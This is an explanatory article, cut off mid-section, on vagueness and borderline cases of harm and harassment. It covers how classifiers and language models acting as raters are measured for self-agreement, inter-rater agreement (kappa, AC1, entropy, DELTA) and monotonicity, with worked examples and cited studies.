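# How Consistently Machine Learning Systems Judge Borderline Cases of Harm and Other Vague, Value-Laden Concepts

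## Vague concepts and borderline cases

Online platforms and AI developers use machine learning systems to judge whether a text, a request or an action is harmful, hateful, offensive or wrong. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe platforms that routinely use large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to moderate content by labelling posts under disputed headings such as "hate speech" or "incitement". Such concepts have clear cases, on which nearly all competent users of the concept give the same verdict, and borderline cases, on which people who know the facts give competing or unstable verdicts. Borderline cases have no agreed answer against which to check a system's verdict. Researchers can instead study how consistent the verdicts are: whether one system repeats itself, whether several systems agree, and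 how their verdicts compare with those of people.

Suppose a manager writes to a junior colleague, copying the whole team: "This is the third report you've botched. If you can't add up, find other work." A moderator must decide whether the message is harassment or only blunt criticism. She may hesitate at first because she doesn't know whether the reports contained errors, whether the two are friends who always write like this, or whether forty similar messages came before. Some answers would settle the question, since forty such messages in a week are harassment and an old joke between friends is not. But she may instead learn that the reports did contain errors, that the manager is curt with everybody, and that the colleague slept badly for two nights and then did better work. Two moderators could know all of this, and everything else relevant about the episode, and still disagree.

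The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A case is relative when one way of settling it fails but another might succeed. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and check whether the result exceeds 30. A case is absolute when no method of inquiry could settle it. Learning more anatomy would not settle whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, because the question itself is incomplete. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" would only replace the question with a different one in the same words. Some philosophers warn against deciding too early that a question is unanswerable. Tracing where a snake's rib cage ends, for instance, answers the seemingly unanswerable question of where its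 tail begins.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing context

A concept is vague when it has borderline cases and no agreed sharp boundary. "Tall" is the standard example, because a man of 180 cm is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Vagueness differs from ambiguity, in which one word has several meanings. "Child" can mean anybody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can resolve this ambiguity by saying which she means. She cannot resolve the word's vagueness in the same way, because if she says that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, listeners will take her to be adapting the word to a special purpose.

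Philosophers and linguists do not all distinguish vagueness from ambiguity in the same way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the competing meanings are very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The difference still matters in practice to someone who has to give verdicts, because picking one of three listed meanings is a different task from picking a point on a continuum.

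Missing context is also a different problem from vagueness. The concept may be clear but the description of the case incomplete, as when a moderator sees one message without the thread around it. More information solves that problem. Vagueness remains even with full context, so once we learn that a speaker meant "tall for a jockey", some jockeys will still be borderline cases.

All three problems apply to "harm". Gur-Arieh and her co-authors point out that "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after a reader settles on one of these, it is often indeterminate whether a particular case qualifies. The manager's message did no physical harm. It may have done reputational harm, since the team read it, but it is unclear how many colleagues must think less of a person before her reputation is harmed. Two bad nights are a borderline case of emotional harm.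 A moderator who saw the message without the history would also lack context.

A word can also be vague because its meaning leaves open which qualities count and how to combine them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "good" and "intelligent" as examples. "Harm" is vague in the same way, since severity, duration, the number of people affected and the sender's intention all seem to matter, but no rule of English fixes their relative weights.

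These distinctions matter when raters (the people, trained classifiers or language models that give the verdicts) disagree. If one rater had reputation in mind and the other had distress, they need a clearer question. If only one had seen the thread, the other needs to see it too. If neither explanation fits, the disagreement probably comes from the vagueness of the concept, and neither remedy will help. A "yes" from one rater and a "no" from the other don't show which of these has happened. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors, who criticize language models for settling on a single reading where several are legitimate, use "ambiguity" for both ambiguity and vagueness because the two so often occur together.

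### The sorites argument and four replies to it

Philosophers study vagueness mainly because of the sorites, an argument attributed to Eubulides of Miletus in about 400 BCE. His example was a heap (*soros* in Greek) that loses one grain at a time. A version about harassment runs:

1. A thousand mildly insulting messages in one day are harassment.
2. If *n* such messages in one day are harassment, so are *n* − 1.
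3. Therefore one mildly insulting message is harassment.

The third line follows from the first by applying the second 999 times. The conclusion is false and the first line is plainly true, so we must reject the second. But in ordinary logic, denying the second line means accepting that for some number *n*, *n* messages are harassment and *n* − 1 are not. Hardly anyone believes that a boundary lies between, say, the 37th message and the 38th. The main theories of vagueness are attempts to solve this problem, and each has different consequences for a rater facing a borderline case.

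Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary, a last harmless number, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view, argues that we could be right about the boundary's location only by luck, because it depends in unpredictable ways on how many speakers use the word. On this view, when two raters disagree over the manager's message, one of them is wrong, although nobody can show which, and a perfectly consistent rater might be consistently mistaken. Most objectors find it unbelievable that loose everyday usage could set such a precise boundary.

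Supervaluationists deny that borderline cases have an answer we don't know. They hold that a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, each of which draws the line somewhere in the borderline region. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise has no truth value. "This message is harassment" would have none, but "either it is harassment or it is not" would be true, since it is true on every sharpening. Oddly, "there is a number at which harassment begins" is also true, although it is not true of any particular number that harassment begins there. Supervaluationists say only that a borderline statement lacks a truth value, which does not by itself mean that a rater may answer either way. Stewart Shapiro, a contextualist philosopher, makes that further claim about competent speakers. On either view, the logic works only if a word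 keeps the same sharpening throughout, so a rater who calls this message harassment has a reason to say the same of a slightly nastier one.

On the degree theory, which logicians develop as many-valued logic, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. The statement that the manager's message is harassment might be true to degree 0.5. The second line of the sorites is then very nearly true at each step, but the tiny errors add up over 999 steps. On this view, a rater would naturally give a graded answer, and forcing a yes or no loses information. One objection is that the theory makes an "or" statement only as true as its truer part, yet people will happily assert "it is either criticism or harassment" when they would assert neither part alone. A degree of truth also differs from a probability, so calling it half true that the message is harassment does not mean there is an even chance that it is.

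Contextualists hold that what a vague word applies to depends on the speaker's situation, much as "tomorrow" refers to a different day each day. Diana Raffman predicted that someone judging a row of colour patches from blue to green will switch to "green" at some point and, if she then goes back along the row, will keep saying "green" for some patches she had called blue. Raffman and two psychologists later ran the experiment and found this effect. So a rater may change a verdict between two occasions without being mistaken on either. Critics reply that the sorites paradox remains even when the cases are shuffled, which removes the influence of neighbouring items.

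So, depending on the theory, a changed verdict can be an error, a permitted choice, a sign that the answer format is wrong, or a legitimate response to a new context. The theories disagree less when the context stays the same, because none of the four gives a rater a reason to answer "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday to the same question about the same message.

### How people judge borderline cases

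People do change their verdicts in this way, and not only about moral matters. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty Princeton undergraduates whether an item belonged to a category, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, and asked them again some weeks later. A separate group of 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. When an item was highly typical (a chair as furniture) or unrelated (a cucumber as furniture), the first group agreed with one another and repeated their own answers. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time. Their self-agreement, the rate at which a rater repeats a verdict on the same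 case, was therefore as low as 78 percent.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear boundary between members and non-members. Their data are good evidence that borderline cases exist, but weaker evidence that fuzzy sets explain them. Epistemicists, who think vague concepts have sharp boundaries that we can't know, would also expect people's judgments to waver, because people would be guessing where the boundary is.

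Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the published data for 482 of the items in 17 categories. The chance that a student said "yes" rose with typicality along an S-shaped curve, and typicality alone predicted about 86 percent of the variance. Clear cases make such a figure easier to reach, so Hampton also looked at only the 324 items for which between 5 and 95 percent of the answers were "yes". The correlation between predicted and observed verdicts was still 0.85. Typicality therefore predicted fairly well which items the students would disagree about.

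Hampton also reports a high correlation between how much an item divided the group and how often individual students changed their own answers about it. If the students had held firm but different definitions of furniture, they would have disagreed with each other, but each would have given the same answer both times.

Of the 482 items, 36 did not fit the curve. Students accepted whales and porpoises as fish less often than the items' typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. Hampton's explanation is that people give more weight to looks when they rate typicality, and more to an item's underlying nature when they decide on membership.

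How people judge a borderline case also depends on the cases presented with it. Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, gave forty native English speakers graded series of objects in random order and asked them to pick out those that fitted a vague description, such as the withered leaves. They all stopped selecting somewhere in the borderline region, though not at the same point. In a second experiment, judgments of a borderline item depended on whether it looked more like the clear positive cases or the clear negative cases presented with it. If moral words behave similarly, a moderator who has just read twenty vicious posts may allow a nasty one that she would otherwise have flagged. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments concerned furniture, fruit and leaves, and the judgments had no consequences like the loss of an account.

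### What changes when the concept is value-laden

A concept is value-laden if applying it also praises, condemns or calls for action, as with "cruelty", "hate" and "harm". Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that moral words have all the usual symptoms of vagueness. They apply in degrees that nobody can measure exactly (one person may be much crueller than another, but not 2.4 times as cruel), they lack sharp boundaries, they have borderline cases, and small changes do not seem to affect whether they apply. They are therefore subject to the sorites paradox. If a barely perceptible pinprick during an injection is not cruel, and very slightly more pain never makes the difference, then inflicting agony is not cruel either.

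Constantinescu uses pornography as his example for "harmful". If watching it does not harm a man on his fortieth birthday, it would not have harmed him the day before, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that it would not have harmed him at seven. The law blocks this reasoning by drawing a line at eighteen. That settles what is legally permitted, but he remarks that nobody thinks it makes "harmful" precise.

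In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) describes two ways moral vagueness arises. Sometimes a moral property depends on an amount, and no exact amount marks the threshold. For example, it is permissible to save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, and thirteen strangers may be a borderline case. Sometimes a property consists of a cluster of features, and a borderline case has only some of them. If moral responsibility involves rationality, self-governance and the capacity to act on moral considerations, an agent with two of the three is neither clearly responsible nor clearly not. Harassment is plausibly vague in both ways, since distress comes in degrees, and repetition, targeting and intent to wound seem to form a cluster.

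Value-laden concepts share these features with other vague concepts, but one difference is that people argue about where the threshold belongs. Two people who disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall can let the matter drop, but two moderators who disagree about the manager's message will each give reasons. One might appeal to the freedom to criticise bad work, and the other to what juniors should have to put up with. Constantinescu similarly describes a borderline case as one with strong reasons both for and against applying the word. The conflict between these reasons makes a single person ambivalent and leads two people to disagree.

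Whether such a dispute has a hidden right answer depends partly on what moral properties are. Dougherty notes that an epistemic explanation is hard to believe for "bald", because linguistic convention alone would have to fix the exact boundary. It is easier to believe for "orangutan", if nature divides the species from others. Philosophers who think that moral properties are part of the structure of the world, independent of how we think of them, can say the same of "wrong". A sharp line that nobody can find is harder to defend if moral properties depend on human attitudes or conventions.

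Value-laden verdicts also have consequences, such as the removal of a post or a disciplinary hearing for the manager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses judges, who face a similar problem. They are not allowed to answer that a case is borderline, so they have to assert more than the evidence supports, and it is unsurprising if irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, sway the result. One proposal is to use a lottery weighted by how close the act comes to being a clear crime. The philosopher Asgeirsson instead separates the question of whether an act is drunk driving from the question of whether it should count as drunk driving. A judge may be no better than anyone else at answering the first, but the second may still have better and worse answers, depending on what the law is for. Similarly, a platform's moderators may be unable to discover whether the manager's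 message is harassment but still be able to defend treating it as harassment under a workplace rule.

### Classifiers, thresholds and language models as raters

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort cases into classes. To build one for harmful text, people first label a large number of messages "harmful" or "not harmful". Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce a penalty for outputs that differ from those labels. Given a new message, the finished classifier computes a score *z* (the logit) and converts it into a probability *p* between 0 and 1, using the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) when there are two classes. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and 0.4 becomes about 0.6. The program learns the boundary between the classes from the examples, so nobody needs to write a definition of harm.

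To turn the probability into a verdict, somebody must choose a decision threshold, the value of *p* at or above which the program outputs "harmful". If the manager's message scores 0.6, the same classifier labels it harmful with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.7. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the setting depends partly on utility, meaning how bad each kind of mistake would be. If leaving up a harmful message is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold that minimises expected loss is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and if removing a harmless message is four times as bad, it is 0.8.

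This calculation assumes that every message is either harmful or harmless, and that *p* is the probability that it is harmful. An epistemicist can accept both assumptions. On the other theories, it is unclear what would count as a "mistake" about a borderline message, and therefore what the costs measure. A score of 0.6 also can't be read as a degree of truth, or as the share of people who would say "yes", unless somebody has checked that it behaves that way.

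A language model can also act as a rater. It learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, usually with further training on examples of good answers. The user writes a prompt that contains the message, a question ("Is this harassment?") and sometimes a written definition, and the model answers in words. Like a classifier, it computes probabilities, in this case one for each possible next piece of text, including "yes" and "no". The software may always pick the most probable continuation, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. A language model that answers in words usually has no explicit threshold that an engineer can read and change, as a classifier does. Where its boundary falls depends on its training, the wording of the prompt and how the software picks the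 answer.

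## How consistency at a boundary is measured

Most measures of consistency count how often several verdicts on the same case match. Many of these figures can look reassuring even when the verdicts on borderline cases match no more often than coin flips would.

### Disagreement within one rater and between two

Suppose a language model labels the manager's message "harmful" with probability *p* on each run of the prompt, and that the runs are independent. Two runs conflict if one gives "harmful" and the other "harmless". This can happen in two orders, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the model's self-disagreement on the message is 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is 9.5 percent at *p* = 0.95 and 48 percent at *p* = 0.6, close to the maximum of 50 percent, which occurs when both labels are equally likely (*p* = 0.5).

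Researchers estimate *p*, the probability that a model answers "harmful", from repeated runs on the same case. If 6 of 10 runs give "harmful", 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs conflict (53 percent). Ten identical answers don't establish that a model always gives the same answer, since a model with *p* = 0.95 will answer "harmful" ten times in a row 60 percent of the time.

Some papers report a flip rate instead, and the definitions differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the share of runs that differ from the most common answer, which would be 40 percent at *p* = 0.6. Two OpenAI models each compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, fifty times per task, and the flip rate averaged 13.6 percent. On a task with a 14 percent flip rate, two runs conflict about 24 percent of the time, so Yagubyan's estimate that about one evaluation in seven would change on a re-run is too low.

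Neither figure measures sensitivity to wording if every run uses the same prompt. A model could call the message harmful on every run of one prompt and harmless on every run of a paraphrase. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested for this in three simulated jobs where a model had to decide whether to take an action, such as recommending a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five paraphrases of each situation, ran each a hundred times, and calculated how much more the model's choices varied between paraphrases than chance would produce. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points.

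Libert and colleagues also compute a measure they call decisiveness, 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 for a rater that always gives the same answer and 0 at *p* = 0.5. It is self-disagreement, inverted and rescaled. They pool the five wordings before computing it, so a low value could mean either that the model's answers vary within each wording or that they are consistent within each wording but differ between wordings.

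For two models, let the second say "harmful" with probability *q*. They disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). How this relates to each model's disagreement with itself takes three lines of algebra:

- Cross-model disagreement multiplies out to *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.
- The mean of the two self-disagreements is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), or *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².
- The difference is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*p* − *q*)².

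Two models disagree with each other at least as often as they disagree with themselves on average, and the difference between these rates equals the square of the gap between their probabilities.

One model's self-disagreement can still be the largest of the three figures. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.95, the models disagree with each other 41 percent of the time, while the first disagrees with itself 48 percent of the time. The second model is therefore slightly more likely than the first to reproduce the first model's last verdict.

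A researcher who runs each model only once can't tell whether two models disagree because they have firm but different boundaries or because their answers vary from run to run. Two models that each label a message harmful with probability 0.5 will disagree half the time, even though they treat it the same way. Running each model repeatedly gives estimates of *p* and *q*, the two models' probabilities of labelling the message harmful, and so of (*p* − *q*)², the part of the disagreement that comes from a difference between the models.

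### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who seldom say "harmful" will agree on most messages even if they ignore the content. If each flags 4 percent of messages at random, they both flag 0.16 percent and both pass 92.16 percent, so they agree on 92.3 percent. This is the base-rate problem, and several coefficients try to correct for it. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the form that many of them share:

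(*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who each give one label per case. It calculates expected agreement, *A*ₑ, from each rater's separate flagging rate. If one rater flags a share *a* of the cases and the other a share *b*, then *A*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters and uses a single rate pooled from all their verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement. It allows missing verdicts, and researchers can weight some disagreements more heavily, so that ratings of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

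Alpha can also measure one model's agreement with itself, if each run counts as a separate rater. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three models each graded the answers in MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, three times, and their alpha values ranged from 0.265 to 0.563. Qwen 3 had the highest value, but it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

Menzner and Leidner stress that the "chance" in these formulas is an assumption about how raters would behave if the content of the cases did not guide them. The assumption matters most when one verdict is very common. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares AI systems from different providers, reports raw agreement of 95.1 percent, but 93.0 percent was expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.29. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments,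 two annotators gave nearly every summary a 4 or a 5. On one quality of the summaries, they gave identical scores 78.6 percent of the time, yet kappa was −0.11.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 for sets of cases on which one annotator chose the same class every time. This result follows from the formula. If one rater always answers "correct" and the other does so 98 percent of the time, observed and expected agreement are both 98 percent, so the numerator of kappa, which is the difference between them, is zero.

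Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if nearly all the cases are alike. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement uses all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike.

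Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, uses a different baseline. For two verdicts, it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the overall share of "harmful" verdicts. AC1 stays high when one verdict is rare, but Menzner and Leidner point out that it can also be positive for raters who answer at random with the same lopsided odds. The two random raters who each flag 4 percent have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.92.

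For harm, that example supports Kraemer's side. If two models both pass a thousand ordinary messages, that is almost no evidence that they draw the line in the same place. But agreement that something is absent can still be useful. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers checking an aircraft for defects, who correctly leave most boxes unticked. A platform also needs its moderators to leave harmless messages alone. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it.

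### How averages hide the borderline cases

Even after correcting for base rates, an agreement score can be high when models disagree about borderline cases. Suppose that among 1,000 messages, 30 are clearly harmful, 950 are clearly harmless and 20 are borderline. Two models flag all 30 clearly harmful messages and none of the clearly harmless ones. Each also flags 10 of the borderline messages, but only 5 of these are the same.

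| Messages | Number | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |
| Clearly harmless | 950 | 0 | 0 | 950 | 100% | undefined |
| Borderline | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 35 | 10 | 955 | 99% | 0.87 |

Over the whole set, each model flags 40 messages, or 4 percent, so the expected agreement is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.9232. Kappa is (0.99 − 0.9232)/(1 − 0.9232), or about 0.87, which is above the 0.8 that *Rating Roulette* gives as the desired level. On the borderline messages, each model flags half, so the expected agreement is 50 percent. The observed agreement is also 50 percent, so kappa is 0, and knowing one model's verdict on a borderline message doesn't help predict the other's. For the clear cases, kappa is undefined because the expected agreement is 100 percent, which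 makes the denominator zero.

Switching to another coefficient doesn't fix this. AC1 is 0.99 for the whole set but still 0 for the borderline messages. These formulas all correct for how common each verdict is, but not for how hard each case is.

Changing the mix of cases can also change kappa, even when every verdict stays the same. If the researchers remove the 30 clear harms, raw agreement stays at 99 percent but kappa falls from 0.87 to 0.49, because the models no longer have obvious harms to agree on. Someone could likewise raise kappa by adding obvious harms to the test, so kappas from different datasets are a poor guide to which pair of models draws its boundaries more alike.

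Real data on self-agreement show a similar problem with averages. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers to prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, and repeated each comparison ten times. The temperature was set to zero, at which the model is supposed to choose the most probable continuation every time. The verdict flip rate was 4.9 percent across all comparisons and about 40 percent among those where the verdict ever changed. These rates imply that all the instability came from roughly one comparison in eight.

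The selection method produces part of this contrast, since comparisons chosen because their verdicts changed must have a higher flip rate than the rest. The verdicts were also about which answer was better, not about harm. A fairer test would identify the borderline cases beforehand, for instance by finding messages on which people had disagreed, and report the results for those cases separately.

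Such a test needs far more borderline cases than a random sample provides. With 20 cases, an observed agreement of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 72 percent. Narrowing that range to five points on either side of 50 takes about 400 cases. If 2 percent of messages are borderline, as in the example, a researcher drawing at random would have to collect about 20,000 messages to find that many.

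### Entropy and the DELTA score

With a panel of raters, a common measure of disagreement on a single case is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

*P*(*y*) is the share of the panel that gave verdict *y*, and the sum runs over the verdicts. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0 bits. A panel of five has 0.72 bits if it splits four to one and 0.97 if it splits three to two, close to the maximum of 1 bit for an even split. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy this way for a panel of interpreters applying written rules.

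Entropy works for any number of possible verdicts, so it suits a question with the answers "hateful", "offensive" and "neither". Its maximum for three answers is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Entropy is also more sensitive to small minorities than the chance that two verdicts conflict. If 5 percent of a large panel dissents on a question with two possible verdicts, entropy is 29 percent of its maximum, while the chance of conflict is 19 percent of its maximum.

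Entropy does not show why raters split. Five raters can divide three to two because they hold firm, opposed views or because each is guessing. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a score, DELTA, that separates these cases. They built it for rules and policies. They use "ambiguity" broadly enough to include vagueness, defining a policy as ambiguous to the extent that people disagree about what it permits.

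A policy's DELTA score is based on a panel's judgments of a set of cases. For each case, raters answer whether the policy permits it and then whether the policy prohibits it. A rater's value *x* is 1 for "yes" then "no", 0 for "no" then "yes", and 0.5 for the same answer to both, which Dong and colleagues treat as an even chance of either verdict. If x̄ is the panel's average for a case, the case's score is 4x̄(1 − x̄), and the policy's DELTA score is the mean over all cases.

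The formula is already familiar. The chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the panel conflict is 2x̄(1 − x̄), and doubling it makes the maximum 1. The case score also divides exactly into two parts:

4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/*n*) Σ *x*(1 − *x*) + 4*s*²

Here *n* is the number of raters and *s*² is the variance of their values. The sum measures indecision within raters, since *x*(1 − *x*) is zero for anyone with a firm view, and the variance term measures disagreement between them. With two raters, the variance term reduces to (*p* − *q*)², the same as the squared gap between two models.

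If five raters have values of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, their average is 0.5, so the case gets the maximum score of 1.0. The one undecided rater contributes (4/5) × 0.25 = 0.2 of that. Disagreement between raters contributes the other 0.8, which is four times the variance of (4 × 0.25)/5 = 0.2. If all five raters had values of 0.5, the score would again be 1.0, but all of it would come from indecision. A drafter might settle the dispute in the first case, where most raters think the rule is clear, and explain the rule in the second, where none of them can tell what it requires.

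A value of 0.5 can also mean that the policy doesn't address the case, rather than that a rater hesitated over a borderline one. One of the policies that Dong and colleagues tested states that the university values courage, including the courage to speak and to listen. A rater may reasonably answer that this neither permits nor prohibits an instructor's post about an assassination attempt, and the formula counts that answer as ambiguity.

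To test the score, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 campus speech policies, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a rule modelled on the legal test for incitement. They also paraphrased 20 real controversies from a free-expression organisation's databases. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. The researchers told them to apply the policy as a referee would, whatever they thought of the speech.

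Dong and colleagues then repeated the exercise with simulated raters. GPT-5 created thirty fictional stakeholders, in pairs with opposing interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions as each of them. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means that both rank the policies in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Dong and colleagues call this correlation moderate, and it is based on 20 policies in one domain.

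The simulated rankings agreed much more closely with each other than with the human ranking. Rankings based on only ten cases and ten simulated raters had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from the full set of cases and raters. Adding more simulated raters of the same kind would therefore do little to close the gap with the human ranking.

Asking models directly to rate a policy's ambiguity worked less well. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated each text from 1 to 7, and their average rating was only weakly associated with the human scores. The method still worked poorly when the prompt described the idea behind DELTA and told the models to imagine cases on which people might disagree. Scores from a dictionary that rates words for concreteness had almost no relationship with the human scores.

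A further test compared direct ratings with DELTA on 20 statements about replacing Australia's head of state. Ten sounded vague, but both sides of the debate would agree on what their key terms referred to. The other ten sounded precise but depended on a contested term. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, and the direct ratings put all 20 in nearly the reverse order. This shows that precise wording can mislead a model that reads a rule without applying it. The test is weaker evidence for DELTA, because Dong and colleagues designed the statements to expose the weakness of direct ratings and wrote the simulated raters to disagree over the contested terms.

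The simulated scores were also used to test whether ambiguous wording helps people compromise. In four online consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment where AI drafted group statements, fewer participants strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, which hardly won over opponents. The data are observational, and nobody compared the simulated scores with human scores in these settings.

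A policy's DELTA score depends on the cases and the panel, so a score of 0.4 from one study can't be compared with 0.6 from another. Cases chosen for their difficulty will make almost any rule look ambiguous.

### Monotonicity

Researchers can also compare verdicts on different cases. If one case is worse than another in every relevant respect, it should not get the milder verdict. A rater that calls the manager's message harassment should also apply that label to a version with an added threat and no mitigating details. This requirement, called monotonicity, is useful for vague concepts because it doesn't assume that there is a correct boundary. The rater may switch from "harmless" to "harmful" anywhere along a series of worsening cases, as long as it doesn't switch back.

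*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes an early test on bail decisions. The test gave the language model GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions that had more or fewer past crimes or a more or less serious charge. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model refused bail on the original record but changed that decision when the record was worse. The records had only a few features, which probably made it easy for the model to follow simple, consistent rules.

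Libert and colleagues turn the requirement into a score. They raised the stakes of each situation in five steps, so that the dearer plan for the elderly customer went from a trivial extra fee to half her monthly pension. At each step they recorded how often the model took the action. They divide the net change from the first step to the last by the total movement along the way:

*M* = |*p*₅ − *p*₁| / Σ |*p*ⱼ₊₁ − *p*ⱼ|

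*M* is the net change in a model's rates across a series divided by their total movement. The extra movement that sampling noise would produce is subtracted from the total, and a series scores 1 if its reversals are within that noise. Ignoring this correction, a model with rates of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 has a net change of 0.8 and a total movement of 1.4, so *M* is 0.57. Without the dip at the third step, *M* would be 1.

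Nine models faced three situations each, and only five of the 27 model-situation pairs scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96 percent of the time at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often with each increase up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth. So most models responded to rising stakes in an orderly way on average, though rewording could swing their choices at a given step.

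This version of the score ignores the direction of movement, so a model that grew steadily more lenient as the harm increased would score 1. The bail test would catch that model because it specifies which record is worse. A model that never changes its answer also scores 1. Since the rates are averages over five wordings, reversals on single wordings can cancel out without lowering the score.

Monotonicity does not determine how a rater should rank two cases when each is worse in some respect. If one message is nastier but another is part of a longer campaign, a rater may rank them either way without violating monotonicity. Libert and colleagues vary a single quantity for this reason, but their test therefore excludes the trade-offs involved in many hard cases of harm.

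### Consistency without correctness

A rater that labels every message "harmless" never disagrees with itself or breaks monotonicity, and a panel of such raters has zero entropy. In the example of 1,000 messages, this rater would agree with either model on 96 percent of them while missing all 30 clear harms. Kappa would reveal the problem, since a rater that never varies scores 0 against any that does. But kappa can't reveal the problem with a rater that flags every message containing an exclamation mark, because two copies of that rater would have a kappa of 1.

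Inconsistency is better evidence of error than consistency is of accuracy. If a case has a right answer, a rater that labels it "harmful" on 60 percent of runs is wrong on at least 40 percent of them, whichever answer is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applies this reasoning to forecasts, which can't be checked for accuracy until the events happen but can be checked for contradictions immediately. Even where a borderline case has no right answer, a contradiction means that whether a manager faces a disciplinary hearing may depend on which run the platform used.

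Passing one kind of test also doesn't guarantee passing another. In the same work on forecasts, a prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite cut serious contradictions between the two from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but serious contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Libert and colleagues add that training a model to score well on their measures could make it rigid, because a fixed preference is the easiest way to be stable. Researchers have to check a consistent rater against an outside standard to find out whether it is also a good one. For borderline cases, they usually compare it with people who disagree among themselves.

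## A simpler test: vague words with a measurable scale

"Warm" is a vague word, but everyone agrees on the order of temperatures, so a researcher can ask "Is it warm?" at 10 °C, 11 °C, 12 °C and so on, and see where a rater's answers change from "no" to "yes". Harm has no such agreed scale, because ranking messages from least to most harmful requires already taking a side on what makes a message harmful. Other vague words do have measurable scales, such as the number of objects for "many", probability for "unlikely", and the time since an event for "recently". *TRAVELER* (2025) describes a survey in which English speakers rated how well words like "recently" fitted an event that happened a given time ago. People also have little at stake in whether 17 °C is warm, so if a model handles these borderline cases badly, moral controversy can't be the reason.

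### The response curve

Plotting the share of "yes" answers against the scale gives a response curve. For a vague word it is usually S-shaped, as Hampton's curves for furniture and fruit were, and two numbers describe it:

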